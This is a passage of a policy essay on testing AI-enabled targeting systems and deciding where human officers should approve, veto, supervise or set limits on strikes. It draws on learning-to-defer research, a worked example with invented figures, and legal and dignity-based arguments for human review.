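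Hegseth has defended this trade-off, saying that he means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". His argument is serious, because soldiers can also die while waiting for a useful weapon, and the services still run their own tests. DOT&E itself wants to combine stages of testing and find faults earlier. But a fault missed before fielding becomes an operational risk, and an AI-enabled weapon may expose civilians to it.

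Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, claims that the Pentagon is adopting AI faster than it can test it. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, she points out that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the timescales of four contracts the Pentagon had awarded for general AI models. The staffing figures support her concern about capacity, but they do not show how well the Pentagon tested any particular targeting system. Most of the test results that could settle this are not public.

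A second GAO review, published in October 2026, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials on six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's principles for responsible AI, and some projects were at an early stage. But Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the division that promotes those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April.

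The June US memorandum calls for rigorous testing of AI across the national security agencies. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, it also provides for a test range and standard methods. Yet the US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April and seen by Bloomberg, envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. When people do less before a strike, the military depends more on tests and on monitoring the system's performance in service. In the October review, officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

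## Using test results to decide where people must decide

Tests can measure how many mistakes an officer catches, but an army must still decide whether to put the officer at the start of the targeting process, at the end or nowhere in it. Davidovic argues that the answer depends on why people want a human involved. Some expect human judgement to make weapons safer. Others want someone to be responsible for the outcome, or think only people can properly apply IHL, because states wrote its rules for humans to carry out. Others are concerned about the dignity of the person attacked or the stability of institutions. In an earlier comment, *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), she argued that policies on AI-enabled weapons rely on human control without distinguishing the ways people can exercise it. According to PRIO (2025), the Oslo institute where she works, she wants policymakers to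 specify why they want people involved, what kind of involvement they want and what they mean to govern.

Each purpose suggests a different place for the officer. If the purpose is accuracy, she belongs wherever she prevents the most harmful errors. Tests may show that she does this by choosing the training data, or that she prevents none. If the purpose is legal judgement, someone must assess before the attack whether it is lawful, though a commander can sometimes make a single assessment for a narrow class of attacks. Responsibility requires a person with enough knowledge and authority to answer for the strike, who may be the operator's superior. Dignity, read strictly, requires someone to consider the particular person about to die, which usually means a decision close to the strike.

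One officer can serve several of these purposes, but her presence guarantees none of them. If she approves a launcher strike in 20 seconds, investigators will be able to identify who approved it, but she may have caught no errors and made no legal assessment. Counting errors can answer only the question about accuracy.

### A procedure for placing people

An army could turn its test results into assigned roles in six steps:

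1. Split the targeting process into functions, such as finding an object, identifying it, forecasting civilian harm, approving the strike and guiding the weapon.
2. List the conditions of use, including the type of target, the terrain, the weather, the number of civilians nearby and the pace of operations.
3. For each function and set of conditions, measure the errors that the machine makes alone and those that remain with a person in each possible role.
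4. Weigh the harm an error would cause, whether anyone could still reverse it, and how much time there is to decide.
5. Assign a role, and name the post that holds it.
6. Test again when the software, the people or the conditions change.

Because a weapon can combine harmless functions with dangerous ones, *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes that developers assess each autonomous capability separately. Few people object to software that plans a robot's path, but many object to facial recognition that picks out human targets. For each capability, developers would record its intended uses, its known risks, and what people should watch for at every stage from design to deployment. Testers would check, for example, whether facial recognition can recognize that someone is wounded or surrendering. The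 same algorithm may also need a separate test for each use. *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan) gives the example of an object-recognition algorithm that could help a tank steer or help its crew choose targets.

INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, proposes giving software more freedom to gather intelligence or classify sensor data, but requiring immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. This fits the test of reversibility, since an officer can discard a bad classification but cannot undo a strike. However, an early error is reversible only if somebody can notice it later. For years, anyone with access to the target database could have corrected the entry for the school in Minab. If an AI agent decides which reports the officer sees, the INSS scheme would give it the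 most freedom where Davidovic thinks the important choices are made.

Davidovic and Regan want armed forces to field AI-enabled weapons only within clearly defined operating conditions, but they acknowledge that it is difficult to say when an environment counts as "new". Test results can help define these conditions. If a weapon's error rate doubles at dusk, for example, the definition should include the time of day. Sand and gravel can share a category if the error rate is the same in both.

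Testers also need to distinguish between roles that look alike on an organisation chart:

| Role | What the person does | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Chooses the types of target, the area and the duration in advance | The system does not start |
| Approving | Accepts or refuses each proposed strike | The strike does not happen |
| Vetoing | Can cancel a proposed strike | The strike goes ahead |
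| Supervising | Watches the system at work and can stop it or take over | The system carries on |

If an officer is distracted for a minute, a wrongful strike will go ahead when she only has a veto, but not when she must approve each strike. This is true even if she has the same screen and files in both cases.

*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) compares such roles in a simulation of a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone scans the roads ahead, and a person or an AI classifies each road as clear or not and chooses the route. The AI is fast, but its accuracy varies with the terrain, while the human expert is slower but more consistent. Changing the person's role significantly changed the results, even though the technology performed exactly as before. Using a larger map with the same density of mines also changed how well some arrangements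 performed relative to others.

*Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, an undated presentation by the same researchers, reports that the AI needed one minute to analyse a stretch of road and the expert needed 30. In one arrangement, a person spent five minutes considering the AI's confidence and sent doubtful stretches to the expert. On average, the AI alone crossed in 75.6 minutes and hit 0.26 mines. People and AI together took 101.8 minutes and hit none. People alone also hit none but took 212 minutes, or 137 according to another slide.

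These simulations represented people as rules in a computer program, so the figures cannot show how real officers would behave. *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives* (Singh, 2026), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, uses the simulation to identify which arrangements are worth testing further with people. An army could likewise use it to narrow a dozen possible roles to two or three before taking officers away from their work for tests.

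### When review is worth its cost

As far as accuracy is concerned, an army should require human review where the expected harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the delay and of the valid targets lost. In symbols, review is worthwhile if

*h*(*M* − *R*) > *d* + *vL*

Here *M* is the number of wrongful strikes expected without review, *R* is the number expected with it, and *h* is the harm each wrongful strike does. On the other side, *d* is the loss caused by the delay, *L* is the number of valid targets that reviewers wrongly reject, and *v* is the military value of each. Delay causes a far greater loss when a ship's gun faces a missile than when the target is a man who sleeps at the same address every night. The rule resembles Wolf's reading of "feasible" precautions.

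Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name "learning to defer". A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can decide a case or pass it to a person. In older designs, the program passed on cases it was unsure about and received a fixed penalty for each one. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that the choice should also depend on how often the person is wrong. If a program is poor at recognising an unusual type of melanoma but the doctor is even worse, the program should decide. If the doctor can run extra tests, the program should pass on more cases.

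*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) later showed how to train both the classifier and the part that decides when to defer, using samples of the expert's past decisions. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives each deferred case a penalty of α if the expert gets it wrong, plus a fixed penalty β for consulting the expert. β plays the same part as the penalty for delay in the targeting rule. But these formulas usually treat all errors by the classifier as equally bad, whereas an army has to distinguish between striking a family and missing a launcher.

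Human review can reduce errors even when the software is more accurate than people on average. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from photographs. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm had one of 4%, but dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so doctors could spend their time on the rest, with several examining each one. Raghu and colleagues assign each case by comparing the algorithm's expected error with that of people who spend a given amount of effort on it.

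An army that copied this approach would have to watch for mistakes that the software makes with confidence. An outdated database entry can look ordinary, so a system that refers only doubtful cases to a person might never have referred the school in Minab. Reviewers should therefore also receive a random sample of the cases in which the software is confident, along with every case that meets a fixed condition, such as a building that nobody has photographed for a month.

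The choice of cases to defer can also affect how well people judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies that software had deferred. When most of the images belonged to one class, participants did worse on that class than people who saw a more even mix. Exploratory analysis suggested that participants expected a balance and began to doubt their own answers when they did not find one. The study did not test targeting decisions, but the same effect would be dangerous there. If the software deferred mostly civilians, an officer who had refused 20 files in a row might approve the next one because so many refusals seemed wrong.

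Workload also affects reviewers' accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert whose accuracy rises with practice and then falls with fatigue, so each case she receives affects how well she handles the next. Testers should therefore give reviewers the mix of files that the software would send them, and run the test for a full shift.

### Two hundred nominations in a desert and in a town

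Suppose an army has tested software that nominates rocket launchers for attack. The results below cover 200 nominations in open desert and 200 in a town. All the figures in this example are invented. A nomination is wrongful if it proposes something the army may not lawfully attack. Careful review takes ten minutes per file, and hurried review takes 20 seconds.

| Setting and review | Wrongful nominations that remain | Valid targets lost | Staff time |
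|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, machine alone | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Desert, careful review | 0.16 | 4 | 33 hours |
| Town, machine alone | 12 | 0 | None |
| Town, hurried review | 9 | 9 | 1 hour |
| Town, careful review | 3 | 15 | 33 hours |

In the desert, the software is wrong once in 1,000 nominations, so reviewers have few errors to find. They prevent 0.04 wrongful strikes per 200 nominations, or one per 5,000. For each one they prevent, the army loses 100 valid targets and uses 833 hours of staff time. In the town, careful review prevents nine wrongful strikes, and for each one the army loses fewer than two valid targets and uses less than four hours of staff time.

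The desert results support setting limits in advance. Deveraux (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, suggests a checklist covering flight paths, the areas where a weapon may engage targets, and how long it may operate without contact with a person. In Deveraux's view, trained and certified staff who plan a lawful attack in this way have exercised the judgement that US policy requires. Good limits may also prevent more errors than review does. If half of the expected mistakes in the desert involved trucks on a single road, closing that road to the system would cut the expected number of wrongful nominations to 0.1, compared with 0.16 under review. The army would also miss any launchers on that road, and would have to weigh those misses against the errors prevented.

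These limits are only as reliable as the evidence that the error rate in the desert is low. If the army had run only 300 trials, all without a failure, it could not rule out an error rate of almost 1%, or about two wrongful nominations in 200.

In the town, the results favour slow approval. Judged only by wrongful strikes, hurried review is better than no review, but almost 5% of the strikes officers approved would still be wrong. Careful review prevents six more wrongful strikes than hurried review and loses six more valid targets. A veto would be a poor substitute because every file an officer failed to reach in time would become a strike.

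If the army cannot spare the 33 hours before the launchers move, it should reduce the number of nominations or keep the software out of the town. Deveraux likewise suggests that armed forces could restrict autonomous weapons over dense urban centres. Even careful review may not be good enough, since three of the 176 strikes that officers approve would still be wrongful. The review rule shows only that using the software with careful review is better than using it without such review. To decide whether to use the software at all, the army would also have to know how many wrongful strikes its analysts would propose without it, and whether the remaining risk was lawful.

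### Who sets the weight on a civilian death

The rule depends on how much weight a wrongful strike is given relative to a lost valid target, which is a value judgment that no test can settle. Leaving staff time aside, careful review is worthwhile in the town if preventing one wrongful strike matters more than keeping 1.7 valid targets, and in the desert only if it matters more than keeping 100. People who choose different weights between two and 100 can therefore still agree on careful review in the town but not in the desert. Someone who chooses 200 would want it in the desert as well.

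If nobody chooses how to weigh a wrongful strike against a lost target, the engineers may do so unintentionally by using an ordinary accuracy score, which counts the two equally. In the town, the machine alone gets 188 of the 200 decisions right, or 94%. With careful review, accuracy falls to 91%, because officers prevent nine wrongful strikes but lose 15 valid targets. A supplier who reported only accuracy could truthfully say that human review made the system worse.

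Political and military leaders who can be held to account for the weight should therefore choose it. They should take legal advice, make the choice before the operation and write it down. An officer on shift or a contractor should not have to invent one. The civilians at risk usually have no say in the choice, which is a good reason to let parliaments or outside inspectors see the figure.

Under the law, the weight can help decide how much checking is feasible, but it cannot make a civilian a lawful target, however valuable the fighters are. The harm from a wrongful strike also varies. A strike on an empty truck might kill nobody, while the one in Minab killed more than 150 people, so leaders need to consider both the number of deaths they expect and the chance of a very bad case. People can also die when a valid target is lost, for example if a launcher that reviewers spared is later used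 to hit a town.

### When conditions change during a mission

Suppose refugees cross the desert on the second day and camp near some of the launchers. If 20 of the 200 nominations now have the town's error rate, the expected number of wrongful nominations rises from 0.2 to about 1.4. The commander who set the limits may have judged the desert correctly that morning, but her judgement no longer holds for a tenth of the nominations.

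*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a similar change. During the first 30 minutes, the modelled operators and AI learned to work together, and the balance between military advantage and the risk to civilians stayed lawful. But in volatile surroundings with many civilians, the operators' trust collapsed faster than the oversight process could reduce the AI's autonomy. This result depends on the modellers' assumptions about how trust behaves. Still, handing a task back to people takes time, and testers can measure that time with real crews.

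Along with the limits, an army could set triggers that require the system to suspend its attacks and consult a person, for example if it detects tents or if its information about the area is more than an hour old. US policy already requires a system that cannot finish within its limits to break off or ask an operator for guidance. Deveraux notes that this burdens units with poor communications. But it is a sensible default in the desert, where the case for attacking without individual approval depends entirely on the limits.

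Triggers work only for changes that someone foresaw and the sensors can detect, and operators may not notice other changes. A short time limit is therefore useful even if no trigger goes off, because someone must look at the desert again before the system continues.

People's abilities also change with their role. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes how an earlier division of work can change the expertise and reliance that later performance depends on. If the software handled every desert launcher for a year, officers would get less practice at recognising launchers, and their careful review in the town might leave five wrongful nominations instead of three. The army would have to test them again even if nobody had changed the software. It might also keep giving them some desert files to preserve their skill, even though this would be a poor way to prevent errors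 in the desert.

### Whether good scores would justify removing people

If the software improved until it performed as well in the town as in the desert, and accuracy were the only reason for review, the army should stop reviewing each nomination. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends using tests to find the parts of a system where a person should do the work instead of AI. An army that assigns work to people on the basis of such tests should, for consistency, be willing to assign work to AI on the same basis. Research on human-AI teams also gives a practical reason to end the review, since adding a person can worsen the results of a system that outperforms that person.

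Reasons of legal duty and dignity are different, and work by Raghu and colleagues helps to explain why. They consider planners who think a machine's error is worse than a person's and therefore multiply the weight given to machine errors by a factor λ. Even a very large λ does not send every case to people, because where the machine makes no errors, λ multiplies zero. The factor can represent a strong dislike of machine errors, but not an objection to a machine deciding correctly. People who argue from dignity or from a duty to judge object to the machine deciding even when it is correct, so a lower error rate does not answer them.

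Such a reason acts as a constraint that rules out some options before anyone compares the scores of the rest. If IHL requires a person to determine whether an attack is lawful, an arrangement in which nobody does so is ruled out even if it scores perfectly. Tests cannot show whether the law imposes this duty, but they can help to show whether an arrangement fulfils it. For example, if officers approve planted errors as readily as correct nominations, it is hard to argue that they are judging the nominations.

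The constraints lead to different arrangements in the example. On the ICRC's reasoning, a commander can meet the legal duty in the desert by judging a narrow class of attacks in advance, so the duty is compatible with the arrangement that has the lower error count. To be responsible for the attacks, she must know the test results and have the authority to refuse the mission. Dignity may require more if the software nominates individual people instead of launchers. If officers then had a clear view and time to think, the presumption in favour of a human decision would apply, and an officer would have to consider each person even though her review prevented only 0.04 errors in 200.

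Davidovic's work suggests a further limit on judging in advance. She disagrees with those who think human judgement during design and testing is enough, because at some point it is too far removed from the outcome to serve most of its purposes. When a simple classifier attacks launchers in a small area for an hour, the commander's choice of target, place and time still explains most of what happens. An AI agent that rewrites its own goals and draws on memories of earlier missions may respond differently to two situations that look the same to the commander. Setting limits might then not satisfy the legal duty or make the commander responsible in any useful sense, even if the agent's error rate were the same as the classifier's.

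Those who care only about results reject constraints of this kind, because following them can lead to more deaths. Suppose the improved software in the town makes almost no mistakes, but while officers review its nominations, several launchers fire and kill 30 civilians. Someone who takes Heller's results-based view would ask why those 30 should die so that a human could confirm targets the machine had already identified correctly. On this view, dignity can at most be given a weight, such as a fixed penalty for every decision a machine makes alone, and saving enough lives would outweigh the penalty.

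Defenders of the legal duty can reply that law often binds people even when breaking it would give them an advantage, as the ban on poison does. States could change such a rule by treaty, but an army cannot suspend it because of a good test result. Those who base the duty on dignity can reply that it is owed to the person under attack, and that benefits to others do not cancel it. That reply is hardest to accept when the others are civilians who will die during the delay.

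The two sides conflict less often than this example suggests. A legal duty that a commander can meet in advance may not reduce accuracy or cause delay. The conflict is sharpest when a constraint requires a decision about each strike and people die because of the delay. An absolute constraint would apply despite those deaths. Anyone who prefers a presumption has to decide how many lives would be enough to override it, and test results again cannot settle how much weight to give the constraint.
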